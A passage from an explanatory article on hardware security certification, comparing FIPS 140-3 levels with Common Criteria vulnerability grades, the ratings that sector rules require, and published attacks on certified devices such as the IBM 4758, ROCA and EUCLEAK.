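| Operator authentication | Not required | By role | By identity | By at least two factors |
| Integrity of the code | Any approved technique | Digital signature or keyed authentication code | Digital signature | Digital signature |
| Entry and output of keys that people deliver | Unencrypted keys allowed | Unencrypted keys allowed | Encryption, a trusted channel or split knowledge | Encryption, a trusted channel or split knowledge |

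### Physical security

NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) describes the physical protections in more detail. NIST later retired the draft and adopted the ISO standard, which places some requirements at different levels. The main steps in physical security are the same in both.

At Level 1, a module needs only production-grade parts with the usual protective coating. Anyone who can reach the device can open it, so its owner has to rely on guards, locked rooms and administrative procedures. Many modules are pure software, and the physical requirements do not apply to them.

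At Level 2, tampering has to leave visible traces. A developer can use seals or coatings that an attacker must break to reach the keys, or fit pick-resistant locks to doors and covers. The covering must be opaque, and the internal construction should not be visible through the ventilation holes. These measures do not erase the keys during an attack. A broken seal reveals an attack only if somebody inspects it, and by then the attacker may already have copied the keys.

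Level 3 also requires a circuit that erases all unencrypted secret keys as soon as someone opens the module's door or removable cover, if it has one. The circuit has to keep working as long as the module holds such keys, so in practice the device needs a battery when it is unplugged. Ventilation holes must also keep out a probe, and the casing or coating must be so strong that breaking through it would probably destroy the module.

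However, the automatic response at Level 3 applies only to doors and covers. If an attacker drills through the wall of the casing, the strength of the material may be the module's only protection. Under the wording of the 2009 draft, a developer could also embed the circuitry in a solid block of hard resin. Such a module would not need a tamper sensor because it has no cover to open.

At Level 4, an HSM must be surrounded by an active barrier that detects drilling, milling, grinding and attempts to dissolve the material. NIST gives the example of a flexible plastic sheet printed with a winding pattern of conductors. A drill that cuts one of the conductors triggers the circuit that erases the keys. For a single chip, the draft instead requires a hard coating. This barrier is passive, but prying it off or dissolving it would probably ruin the chip.

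Resin and plastic can soften in heat and become brittle in cold. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), NIST's supplement to the international test methods, requires testers to check the hardness at both ends of the module's intended temperature range. The developer specifies that range, and an attacker could use a heat gun or liquid nitrogen to heat or cool the module beyond it.

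### Voltage and temperature

Attackers can use abnormal conditions against the electronics as well as the casing. Extreme cold can preserve the contents of some memory chips after the power fails, which gives an attacker time to read keys that should have disappeared. An abnormal voltage can cause a processor to make errors or skip a check.

At Level 3, the developer can choose between environmental failure protection and environmental failure testing. With environmental failure protection, the module continuously measures its temperature and voltage, and must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets if either leaves the normal range. With environmental failure testing, the laboratory takes the module beyond its normal range and confirms that it keeps working normally, shuts down or erases the secrets. This second option does not require sensors.

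Level 4 modules must have the protective features; testing alone is not enough. This is stricter than the 2009 draft, which required either protection or testing at Level 4 and neither at lower levels. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing from 20 November 2026, so the programme is still working out how to apply these rules.

Shutting down is safer than continuing to run with errors, but it leaves the keys in the module. If an attacker cools a Level 3 or Level 4 device until it switches off, the tamper response has to protect the keys from then on.

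Protection against fault injection is a separate requirement that begins at Level 4. A typical voltage glitch lasts a tiny fraction of a second, and an attacker times it to hit one particular instruction. A Level 3 module can pass every test at high and low voltage and still be vulnerable to such a glitch.

### Operators, keys and code

An attacker may try to log in as an operator instead of opening the device. Level 1 modules do not have to authenticate operators. A Level 2 module must check that an operator is authorized to act in a role, such as administrator, but several people can share one password for that role. At Level 3 and above, the module must verify each operator's identity.

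Both levels allow a password as the only factor, so an attacker who steals an administrator's password can log in. Level 4 prevents this by requiring at least two of three factors: something the operator knows, something the operator has, and a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint.

Keys are also exposed while people move them in and out of the module. At Levels 1 and 2, an administrator may type in a key in readable form, so the administrator knows it. At Levels 3 and 4, the key must be encrypted, sent over a trusted channel that other software cannot read, or split into components held by different people, a method known as split knowledge.

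Suppose an organisation wants to split a 256-bit key *K* between two employees. It generates a random 256-bit number *A*, gives it to the first employee, and gives the second employee

*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*

where ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The module recovers the key by computing *A* ⊕ *B*. Either component alone is a random number, and every possible key remains equally likely to someone who has only one of them. Cutting the key in half would not work. Each employee would then know 128 bits and would have only 2¹²⁸ possibilities left to try, instead of 2²⁵⁶.

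Schaffer requires the developer to explain why a person who lacks one component learns nothing about the key except its length, and the tester to verify the explanation. At Level 3, the module must also authenticate each person separately. A dishonest administrator would therefore need an accomplice. But split knowledge is only one of the three permitted methods, so a Level 3 validation does not establish that loading or exporting a key takes two people.

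The requirements for code tighten in a similar way. At Level 1, the module may check its software against a plain hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program. An attacker who can replace the program may be able to replace the stored hash too. Level 2 allows a keyed authentication code, which stops this attacker unless they can also get the key. From Level 3, the module must verify a digital signature, which the attacker cannot forge without the signer's private key.

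Every module must offer a way to erase its unprotected keys. At Level 1, the operator can do this by following a procedure, while at higher levels the module itself must erase the keys. Encrypted keys are exempt, as are keys inside another validated module that the module contains. After a successful erasure, a stolen HSM may still hold encrypted keys, which are only as safe as the key that encrypts them.

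### How laboratories test a module

The international test standard, ISO/IEC 24759, breaks the requirements down into numbered statements. For each one, it lists the evidence the developer must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. Schaffer adds that testers must either cite and summarise the documents they relied on or describe their method, tools and result, because a yes or no is not sufficient.

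Many of the steps concern documents. For example, the tester checks that a block diagram shows the cryptographic boundary and all major components, and that each connecting line is labeled with the type of information it carries. If the developer's reasoning about zeroization is unclear, the tester must ask for more information, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

Other steps involve the working module. To test zeroization, the tester works out which keys are present, commands the module to erase them, and then tries to use each one. The tester also checks that the erasure finishes before an attacker could recover the keys. For software at Level 2, the tester configures the operating system as the developer specifies and then tries to read or change keys without authorisation.

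These steps resemble attacks, but the tester knows in advance which ones to try. The tester does not have to make an open-ended search for weaknesses, as Common Criteria evaluators do from AVA_VAN.2 upwards. In the nearest equivalent, the developer lists the module's entries in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the tester checks that each one is either irrelevant to security or properly mitigated. Common Criteria evaluators have to search public sources themselves, even at AVA_VAN.1.

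A fixed list has advantages. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes the test methods as a way to make testing objective and consistent across laboratories. Prescribed steps also give a laboratory less room to favour a paying customer. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the testing company Lightship, called the process "highly prescriptive".

However, a module can meet every requirement and still have a serious flaw that no test on the list would reveal. Researchers have broken validated devices at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

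### What the levels say about attackers

NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries. It does not assign them to levels or mention foreign intelligence services. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified information.

The 2009 draft describes the levels mainly by the environments they suit. Level 1 is for environments that provide their own physical and network security, and Level 4 is useful in places without physical protection. At Level 3, the module should have a "high probability" of detecting direct physical access and responding to it. NIST does not quantify that probability or state how skilled the intruder might be. The glossary defines a "strong" enclosure partly as one that is "not easily defeated", without specifying how much effort an attacker would need.

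Two HSMs can therefore have the same level but very different resistance to attack. Suppose a skilled technician could get through one module's casing in an afternoon without triggering the sensors, while a specialist laboratory would need three months to do the same to the other. If both have the required features and pass the listed tests, both are Level 3 modules. A Common Criteria evaluator who found these attacks would give the two attacks different scores.

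The idea of grading protection against tampering goes back to work at IBM around 1990, and there it was closely linked to attackers. Weingart and colleagues proposed a system for rating the physical security of computing equipment by how difficult it is to attack. In 1991, Abraham and colleagues divided attackers into three classes:

- **Class I, clever outsiders:** intelligent people with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who usually exploit an existing weakness.
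- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders:** people with specialist training and experience, who understand parts of the system and may have access to most of it, often with advanced tools.
- **Class III, funded organisations:** teams of specialists with complementary skills and a great deal of money, who can analyse the system in depth and design new attacks. They may recruit insiders.

The classes distinguish between attackers who can have the same point total. The patient amateur and the well-connected team described earlier both scored 24 in the Common Criteria table, but the amateur belongs in Class I and the team is much closer to Class III. But the classes are too broad to distinguish an attack that takes two months from one that takes three.

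FIPS 140 also has ascending levels, but they grade features. The standard gives no basis for matching Levels 2, 3 and 4 with the three IBM classes.

### Side channels and the change from FIPS 140-2

NIST published the first public draft of FIPS 140-3 in 2007. It had five levels, but the 2009 draft returned to four. NIST could not reach consensus on a new edition until the ISO standard appeared in 2012. The 2019 edition has separate areas for software and firmware security and for non-invasive security. For Level 4 modules, it introduces multi-factor authentication and no longer requires developers to produce a formal mathematical model.

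Non-invasive security was supposed to be the biggest change. Sealed casings and tamper-responding envelopes do not detect attacks that only measure power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Under the ISO standard, developers who claim protection against such attacks must document it at Levels 1 and 2, and laboratories must test it at Levels 3 and 4.

To test the protection, a laboratory needs a metric that sets how many measurements to take and how much leakage counts as a failure, because every device leaks some information. The ISO standard leaves these metrics to its Annex F, which each country's validation authority may replace with its own list.

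NIST does not appear to have approved any metrics. Its replacement for Annex F, Special Publication 800-140F, dates from March 2020. A revision had been in draft since August 2021, according to NIST's overview of the standards, last updated in November 2025. The guidance that NIST announced between July 2023 and November 2026 introduces no metrics either. The QASM's security policy is consistent with this, since the module reached an overall Level 3 with non-invasive security marked as not applicable.

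As a result, a Level 3 or Level 4 validation does not show that a module resists side-channel attacks. The HSM from the earlier examples failed AVA_VAN.5 because of a 24-point power measurement attack. The same HSM could reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-3, because no laboratory would have to try the attack.

Developers can still describe their side-channel protections under "mitigation of other attacks", the area for attacks without testable requirements. Up to Level 3, the developer only has to specify the protection. A buyer concerned about side channels needs other evidence, such as a Common Criteria certificate at a high AVA_VAN grade.

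### The position in late 2026

Under NIST's transition rules, modules validated under FIPS 140-2 could stay on the active list for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first. On that date, NIST moved the remaining validations to the historical list. According to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems but should not include them in new purchases. An HSM validated at Level 3 kept the same casing, sensors and firmware after the move, so it was no easier to attack.

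ISO/IEC published a new edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in February 2025, with reworded requirements and a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. The new edition also defines attestation, which lets a module prove to an outside party what code and settings it contains. atsec's *Exciting News* reports that staff of the validation programme helped refine the text through a working group with laboratories and developers.

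The programme has not switched to the new edition. In November 2025, its website still listed the 2012 edition as the basis for validation, and its guidance announcements up to 20 November 2026 do not mention a change. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, a report from an industry conference, describes a talk that identified areas where the programme would have to issue guidance before adopting the new edition.

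Adoption could introduce side-channel testing, because the new Annex F refers to ISO/IEC 17825, which contains test metrics for Levels 3 and 4. If NIST kept that annex, laboratories would have a pass mark for leakage. But NIST could replace it, as it did with the previous one.

Developers also face long waits. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, acknowledges that the programme's reviews have historically struggled to keep pace. Keyfactor, a security software vendor, estimates that validation takes 18 to 30 months. If that is right, a developer who started in January 2025 would have finished between July 2026 and July 2027, and could easily have missed the September deadline. NIST is working on a system that lets laboratories submit their reports automatically.

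The deadline also changed how many modules are validated at each level. Level 4 validations have always been rare, while Level 3 is common among HSMs. Counts from before 21 September 2026 include FIPS 140-2 modules, so they overstate how many Level 3 and Level 4 modules agencies can now buy. Neither group includes pure software modules, because their overall level cannot exceed 2.

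## Which ratings are required for which secrets

Whoever owns the secret chooses the FIPS 140 level, and whoever writes the security target chooses the Common Criteria grade. But for many valuable secrets, an industry body or a legislator has already made that choice. Their rules usually require a particular rating for the device and also set requirements for the building and the people around it.

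### Keys of web certificate authorities

A certificate authority (CA) vouches for the identity of websites by signing their certificates. Anyone who steals its private key can impersonate almost any website to browsers that trust the CA.

The CA/Browser Forum (2026), an association of CAs and browser makers, requires each CA to keep this key in a device validated at FIPS 140 Level 3 or certified under Common Criteria at EAL4 or higher. If the device qualifies through Common Criteria, its protection profile or security target must include requirements to protect the key against known threats. The rule does not specify an AVA_VAN grade, and EAL4 alone includes only AVA_VAN.3, which a product can meet even if a well-equipped expert could break it in a month.

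The same rules cover staff and procedures in more detail than the device. Before people start work on certificates, the CA must verify their identity and trustworthiness. At least two people in trusted roles must act together, in a physically secured environment, to back up, store or recover the key. Creating a key also takes several people, each with only part of the secret knowledge. To create a root key, on which all the CA's other keys depend, staff must follow a written script. An auditor must watch, or the CA must record the procedure on video, and the auditor then reports whether the CA followed the script. Every account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued needs multi-factor authentication.

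These controls address a risk outside the device's rating, a fraudulent request from an authorised account.

A root certificate can be valid for about 25 years, much longer than most hardware certificates. The Forum's text of July 2026 still accepts devices validated at FIPS 140-2 Level 3, so a CA can apparently keep using an HSM that NIST moved to the historical list in September.

The CA/Browser Forum (2022) has a weaker rule for the keys that software publishers use to sign their programs. It accepts devices rated FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL4+, including devices in a cloud service, and requires the CA to verify that the publisher uses one.

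### Qualified signatures in the EU

Under EU law, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Many people sign through a trust service provider, a company that keeps their signing keys in its HSMs. The protection profile for these HSMs, EN 419221-5, requires EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5. Utimaco's *Security Target Lite for CryptoServer Se-Series Gen2 CP5* (2020) shows what the profile requires of an HSM on a plug-in card.

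The provider must run the HSM where only authorised administrators can enter. It must also protect the device from theft, inspect it for tampering and keep no more backups than it needs. Restoring an HSM from a backup takes at least two administrators, and an auditor reviews the log. The profile also protects customers from the provider's staff. Once an administrator has assigned a key to a customer, nobody can export it, and the administrator cannot reset the password or other data that authorises its use.

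According to Utimaco's security target, physical attacks are unlikely to be within the scope of the AVA_VAN.5 evaluation, because the HSM stands in a protected environment. The rating therefore probably doesn't show that the HSM would withstand a skilled attacker with a drill. Its tamper protection only has to match Security Level 3 of ISO/IEC 19790:2012, the standard behind FIPS 140-3. ENISA's *Hardware assessment in EN 419221-5 (HSM PP)* (2025) confirms that the protection profile refines its physical requirements towards that standard.

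The HSM discussed earlier failed AVA_VAN.5 because a thief could steal it and extract its key in four days. Under EN 419221-5, evaluators could probably disregard that attack because the provider is supposed to prevent the theft.

The EU's new digital identity wallets are apps in which people store official credentials. A recital in the wallet rules, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, also calls for an EAL4 evaluation and a vulnerability analysis "comparable to AVA_VAN.5" for the device that protects a wallet's keys.

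### Passports and payment cards

A government cannot guard a passport chip after issuing it. The holder carries it for years, and a criminal who wants to study one can steal a passport or apply for one. The chip therefore has to resist physical attacks without help from its surroundings.

According to Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification of chip-based identity documents*, national and European rules require at least EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 for the software in passports, residence permits and identity cards. Eurosmart, an industry association, considers AVA_VAN.5 the key part because it takes this rating to show that attackers cannot tamper with the software using state-of-the-art methods, skills and equipment. That is the aim, but a product can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if sufficiently difficult attacks would succeed against it.

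The requirement also has to hold for a long time. Eurosmart gives the example of software that enters use one year after certification, goes into new passports for three years and stays in use until the last of them expires ten years later, 14 years after certification. Eurosmart advises governments to prepare for weaknesses by using software from several suppliers, introducing newer versions regularly and planning how they would restrict or replace affected documents.

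Evaluations of one passport function, Basic Access Control, may use AVA_VAN.3 instead of AVA_VAN.4 or 5. In Basic Access Control, a border terminal accesses the chip with a key derived from details printed in the passport, such as the document number and date of birth. An attacker who knows or can guess these details can derive the same key, however well the chip resists tampering. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation by the group drafting an EU standard for smartcards, describes this function as the only agreed exception to the higher levels.

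Payment cards contain similar chips, but their main security requirements come from the card networks. The networks' joint body, EMVCo, runs its own security evaluations, so a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5 is not a universal legal requirement for a bank card. Banks can block a card as soon as they suspect fraud. Eurosmart notes that this kind of risk management is common for bank cards, while governments are usually reluctant to accept risks with identity documents.

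### Payment terminals

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded, sets minimum scores for attacks on payment terminals. Version 6 of its terminal requirements, from 2020, has different thresholds for different attacks:

| Goal of the attack | Minimum total score | Minimum score for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a key that protects customers' PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Defeat the tamper protection to plant a bug that records PINs | 26 | 13 |
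| Tamper with the chip card reader | 20 | 10 |

A terminal fails if an attack scores below either threshold. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to plant a bug that scores 22 points for development but only 6 for exploitation. The total of 28 is high enough, but the terminal fails because exploitation must score at least 13. ENISA's pass marks apply only to the total, so PCI's rule is better suited to a device used in thousands of shops.

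The 35 points for PIN keys match ENISA's pass mark for AVA_VAN.5 on security boxes, but the two are not equivalent because PCI laboratories use their own points table.

Shops cannot lock their terminals away from customers, so PCI's data security standard requires them to inspect terminals periodically and train staff to notice tampering. Separate PCI rules require dual control and split knowledge when people load keys that protect PINs.

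### How EU law uses the AVA_VAN grades

EU legislators can refer to the EUCC levels "substantial" (AVA_VAN.1 and 2) and "high" (AVA_VAN.3 to 5) instead of writing a points threshold for each product. A recital of the EUCC regulation (on EUR-Lex) justifies using AVA_VAN on the grounds that its five components provide the main elements needed to analyse a product's vulnerabilities. Buyers are meant to choose an assurance level according to the risk of the intended use.

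The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) defines an AVA_VAN level by the product's resistance "in its operational environment". An HSM in a guarded room and a passport chip in a criminal's laboratory can therefore both have AVA_VAN.5, although evaluators considered very different attacks for each.

The "high" level is so broad that a law requiring only a "high" certificate allows AVA_VAN.3, so legislators who want the top grade have to name it, as the wallet rules do. Industry schemes also have their own levels, which do not match the European ones. GlobalPlatform's white paper *The EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* (2022) covers this mismatch.

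The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, will extend the use of the upper grades. The draft standard prEN 50764 requires AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 for the chips and operating systems of smartcards and similar devices. iTeh Standards lists its planned publication date as February 2027. A companion standard, prEN 18330, covers products that combine such a chip and operating system with applications.

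The drafters of the standard for applications proposed a method for deriving the requirements from the possible harm and the expected attacker. Their preliminary version, in CEN-CENELEC's slides, has three risk profiles:

| Harm if an attack succeeds | Moderate attack potential | High attack potential |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm to privacy or to personal or business assets | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
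| Substantial harm, including to an organisation's data or significant assets | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
| Danger to people, organisations or states, with recovery perhaps impossible | Profile 3 | Profile 3 |

In their example, a compromised application would endanger employees, and the expected attack scores 33 points in the smartcard table. The high band begins at 31 points, so the application falls under profile 3 and has to meet AVA_VAN.5. In the bottom row, the profile is the same for both types of attacker. If profile 3 always leads to AVA_VAN.5, severe harm can raise the grade even when the drafters expect only moderate attacks. The value of the secret thus plays a direct role, unlike in the points tables.

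Manufacturers can comply with the Act by having the product assessed against the new standard, obtaining an EUCC certificate or using a process of their own. For applications on secure chips, a third party has to assess the product at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 in all three cases, apart from the passport exception. An EUCC certificate may not cover everything the Act requires, because the Act applies to the whole product throughout its life and the target of evaluation may be only part of the product.

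The drafting group includes card makers, a chip company and evaluation laboratories. They know these attacks well, but they already work at the upper grades, so they can meet strict requirements more easily than a newcomer could.

### The US approach

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use modules validated under FIPS 140. They generally choose the level themselves, but other standards sometimes set it. For example, NIST's FIPS 201-3 requires Level 2 overall and Level 3 physical security for federal employees' identity cards. A European identity card, which holds similar secrets, needs AVA_VAN.5.

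The second set of rules covers national security systems, such as military networks. Agencies that buy commercial security products for these systems must choose ones listed by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US certification body for Common Criteria. NIAP lists a product only if its evaluation followed an approved protection profile exactly. These profiles typically require a low grade of vulnerability analysis. The profile for network devices, such as routers, specifies AVA_VAN.1, under which evaluators mainly search public sources for possible vulnerabilities.

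Much of the assurance comes from prescribed tests. Groups of experts from government, industry and laboratories each write the tests for one type of product and publish them in a supporting document. One such group, the Dedicated Security Component iTC, writes requirements for components that store and process secrets inside phones and other devices. Evaluators must follow its supporting document, and members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the resulting certificates.

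NIAP wants requirements that every laboratory can test with the same result, and evaluations that finish while the product is still current. It adopted this approach after years of EAL-based evaluations, in which developers wrote their own security targets. A product could earn a high EAL for a narrow set of functions, and two firewalls with the same EAL could have been tested for different things. A fixed profile lets buyers compare products directly.

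European authorities put more weight on attacks that nobody anticipated when writing the tests. An attacker with a passport chip can spend months inventing a new method, and a fixed list of tests would not show whether the chip resists it. The authorities rely on shared guidance on attacks to keep laboratories consistent.

The disagreement is partly due to differences between products. A router's manufacturer can release a fix within days, so a quick evaluation that many manufacturers can afford may do more for security than a slow, thorough one. According to CEN-CENELEC's slides, updating a smartcard in use is often impractical, and issuers usually replace the card. A flaw missed in a chip's evaluation can therefore persist for years, which justifies a more expensive search.

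The National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme requires two independent layers of encryption for classified data, so an attacker who breaks one product still has to break the other. The US government therefore does not rely on AVA_VAN.1 alone to protect classified information.

Developers who sell in both markets often have to pay for both kinds of evaluation. Eurosmart describes international recognition of EUCC certificates as a significant uncertainty in *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, its response to a proposed amendment. It asks the EU to keep accepting protection profiles from the international arrangement after 2027.

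### Whether a FIPS level can be translated into an attack potential

Buyers who know one scheme would like a table that converts its ratings into the other. The existing rules seem to contain the start of one:

| Secret | FIPS 140 level | Common Criteria rating |
|---|---|---|
| Software publisher's signing key | Level 2 | EAL4+ |
| Web CA's private key | Level 3 | EAL4 or higher |
| Key for qualified signatures | Level 3, for physical protection only | EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 |

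The rules pair EAL4 with both FIPS 140 Level 2 and Level 3, so they do not establish a single equivalent. The CA/Browser Forum's two rules only state which certificates it accepts for a given purpose. They do not imply that devices with either certificate take the same effort to break.

The last row is easier to mistake for a general conversion, because EN 419221-5 itself links AVA_VAN.5 to Level 3. It does so only because it also requires guarded premises and regular inspections. Without them, a device with Level 3 physical protection might fall to an attack rated far below the pass mark for AVA_VAN.5. A buyer who applied the same conversion to a passport chip would assume that a Level 3 chip resists high attack potential in a criminal's laboratory, although no FIPS tester has checked that it does.

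HSMs that have earned both certificates show how the schemes complement each other. Thales's Luna 7 and Entrust's nShield XC, for example, have both been through FIPS 140-2 validation at Level 3 and certification against EN 419221-5. The two types of certificate answer different questions:

| Question | FIPS 140 Level 3 | EN 419221-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the HSM have the required cryptography? | Testers check approved algorithms and self-tests | Algorithms need the endorsement of a recognised authority |
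| How strong is the tamper protection? | Level 3 features | The same Level 3 features |
| Has anyone searched freely for flaws in the design and code? | Not required | Required, at AVA_VAN.5 |
| Does it resist attacks that measure its emissions? | Not tested | Partly left to the premises |
| Can one administrator restore a backup? | Not excluded in general | No, at least two must take part |

The Common Criteria certificate adds the most assurance about software and interfaces. An evaluator might find that a sequence of valid commands makes the HSM release a key, a flaw that the FIPS tests could miss. The FIPS validation adds tests of approved cryptography and makes the HSM eligible for US federal purchases. The two certificates largely overlap on physical attacks because both apply the Level 3 requirements.

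A FIPS 140 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate may both leave electromagnetic emissions untested. NIST has no approved test for them, and EN 419221-5 makes the owner of the premises partly responsible for protecting against them, according to the risks there. A buyer cannot assume that AVA_VAN.5 on an HSM includes the extensive side-channel testing that smartcards undergo. The security target shows what the laboratory had to consider. The buyer also has to check that both certificates cover the same hardware and firmware versions, since an update may be validated under one scheme before the other.

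No formula could fix the conversion, because an attack potential describes a particular attack and a FIPS level describes a set of features.

Evaluators can still reuse evidence from one scheme in the other. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (Loiseaux, 2026) describes this approach for a draft EU standard on devices with security boxes, which are already subject to several certification schemes with different levels. The drafters plan to convert evidence from other schemes into individual EUCC requirements, with extensions defined by ENISA. A FIPS report could then support the claim that an HSM erases its keys when someone opens the cover, but a laboratory would still have to determine how much effort it takes to get in another way.

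## Certified products that were later broken

Researchers have extracted keys from a device validated at FIPS 140 Level 4 and from products with chips certified at AVA_VAN.5. In some cases the flaw was in a part that nobody had evaluated. In others, evaluators assessed the flawed part but missed the flaw, because nobody had yet published such an attack or because the evaluation was poor.

### Flaws outside the evaluated part

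The IBM 4758, an HSM for banks, was the first module validated at Level 4. Anyone who tried to open it had to get past several layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed how to extract its keys without opening it.

Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, explain that the evaluation covered the hardware and core software but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM program that enforced the banks' rules for using keys. IBM designed the CCA so that no single employee could obtain the most sensitive keys. But for compatibility with older systems, the CCA also supported short keys that a computer could find by trying every possibility. By combining permitted commands, one insider could make the HSM export its strong keys under protection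 hardly stronger than a short key. The search took two days on a development board that cost about $1,000.

The Level 4 rating was correct for the hardware, and none of the physical protections failed. But the property that mattered to the banks depended on the CCA, which no laboratory had evaluated.

In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, of the hardware wallet company Ledger, also used commands to attack an HSM, one whose maker supplied major banks and cloud providers. Flaws in the device's software let someone without a login take control of it remotely, read all its keys and install altered firmware that survived an update. The manufacturer released corrected firmware. The tamper protection was irrelevant to this attack too, and FIPS 140 does not require testers to search freely for such flaws.

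A security target can also exclude the most likely attack. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of certificates and known vulnerabilities, gives the example of a certified network camera. Its certification report states that attackers have no chance of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network. Evaluators therefore probably did not test the network interface. The study also mentions anecdotal evidence that some developers narrow the target of evaluation to avoid fixing flaws.

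Murdoch and colleagues compare the present schemes with the Ware Report, which advised the US Department of Defense on this problem in 1970. The report recommended certifying a system's design, certifying each installation, including its staff and procedures, and recertifying periodically. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify designs. For the 4758, an installation certification would have had to cover the HSM, the CCA and the bank's procedures together. Audits of web certificate authorities and signature providers fill part of this gap, but a bank that simply buys a validated HSM has no equivalent audit.

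### Payment terminals that did not meet their requirements

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reported attacks on two PIN entry devices common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought both models online for less than $20 each.

Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which accepted a terminal if it met any one of four conditions:

- defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal
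- the terminal would detect a bug that records PINs
- inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours
- inserting it would cost more than $25,000

Neither terminal met any of them. With some practice, the researchers could attach a tap in minutes, using a bent paperclip or a needle and a short wire. The tap recorded the PIN and enough card data to copy the magnetic strip, and the copy worked in cash machines that did not read chips. Criminals were already attacking the Ingenico model in similar ways.

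The tamper protection mostly worked as designed and protected the terminals' own cryptographic keys fairly well. But the PIN and card details travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, over an easily accessible connection. A tester who checked only for meshes and switches would have found that the terminals had them. Visa's conditions required an estimate of what a successful attack would cost, and that estimate must have been badly wrong.

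The Ingenico terminal was also advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues asked for the certification report but were refused, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the work. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but no certification body had taken part. APACS called such products "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified", a difference few shopkeepers would notice. GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in the UK, appeared to have no interest in stopping this use of the name.

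The University of Cambridge team had reported the flaws in November 2007. In February 2008 it put questions to APACS, GCHQ, Visa, Verifone (which by then owned the Dione brand) and Ingenico, which did not reply.

The evaluation was weak, and it did not receive the review that is supposed to catch weak evaluations. The people at risk also had no influence over it. Merchants bought the terminals from a list that banks had approved, while cardholders could lose money and be accused of negligence. Murdoch and colleagues report that banks cited certification as evidence in disputes, often without disclosing the reports. The researchers recommend publishing the reports and recertifying products when criminals gain new abilities.

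### Mistakes inside certified cryptography

The chips in the following cases had genuine certificates, and the flaws were in cryptographic code, which is central to what such chips do.

ROCA, published in 2017, was a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, in a way that made them much easier to break. An attacker could calculate the private key from the public key without touching the card. The discoverers estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key, a common size, would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing time.

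A card with this flaw produced keys that worked normally, so functional tests would not have revealed it. Measuring the chip's power use would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the keys themselves. The public keys had recognisable statistical properties, so an evaluator who knew what to look for could have found the flaw by examining them. Common Criteria leaves the mathematical quality of algorithms to others, which may be one reason evaluators missed it.

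Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 products may not use the flawed function, but their owners had to find out whether they did. In June 2017 an incident report to all EU members named two affected products but not the Estonian identity card, which used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the card.

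In 2019 two research groups published timing attacks. TPM-FAIL affected a trusted platform module from STMicroelectronics, and Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard. Both products had Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. The time each product took to sign a message depended slightly on a secret number, so the researchers could work out the private key by timing many signatures, without opening the chip.

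The flaw in the Athena card probably came from a mistake in combining certified parts. The card's chip came with a certified library that had "secure" and "fast" functions. According to the library's security target, the fast functions had no protection against power analysis. The card's developer seems to have used them by accident. The library's certificate was accurate, but the evaluators of the finished card should have noticed the mistake. ENISA now warns evaluators of such composite products that a developer may not have followed the recommendations supplied with the chip.

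The discoverers of TPM-FAIL identified one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable firmware versions. For Minerva, they found 32 potentially vulnerable certificates that directly reference the certificates of products with the flawed library.

### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for signing in to websites. The device contains a secure element, a chip designed to protect keys even from an attacker who has physical possession of it. Infineon made the chip and its cryptographic library, and both had been certified at AVA_VAN.5.

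The YubiKey signs messages with an algorithm called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *r* and *s* form the signature, and *N* is a public constant. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

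Infineon's library found *k*⁻¹ with a method based on Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions. The time each step takes depends on the numbers, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions reveal it. The library first multiplied *k* by a random number to hide it, but the random number was too small.

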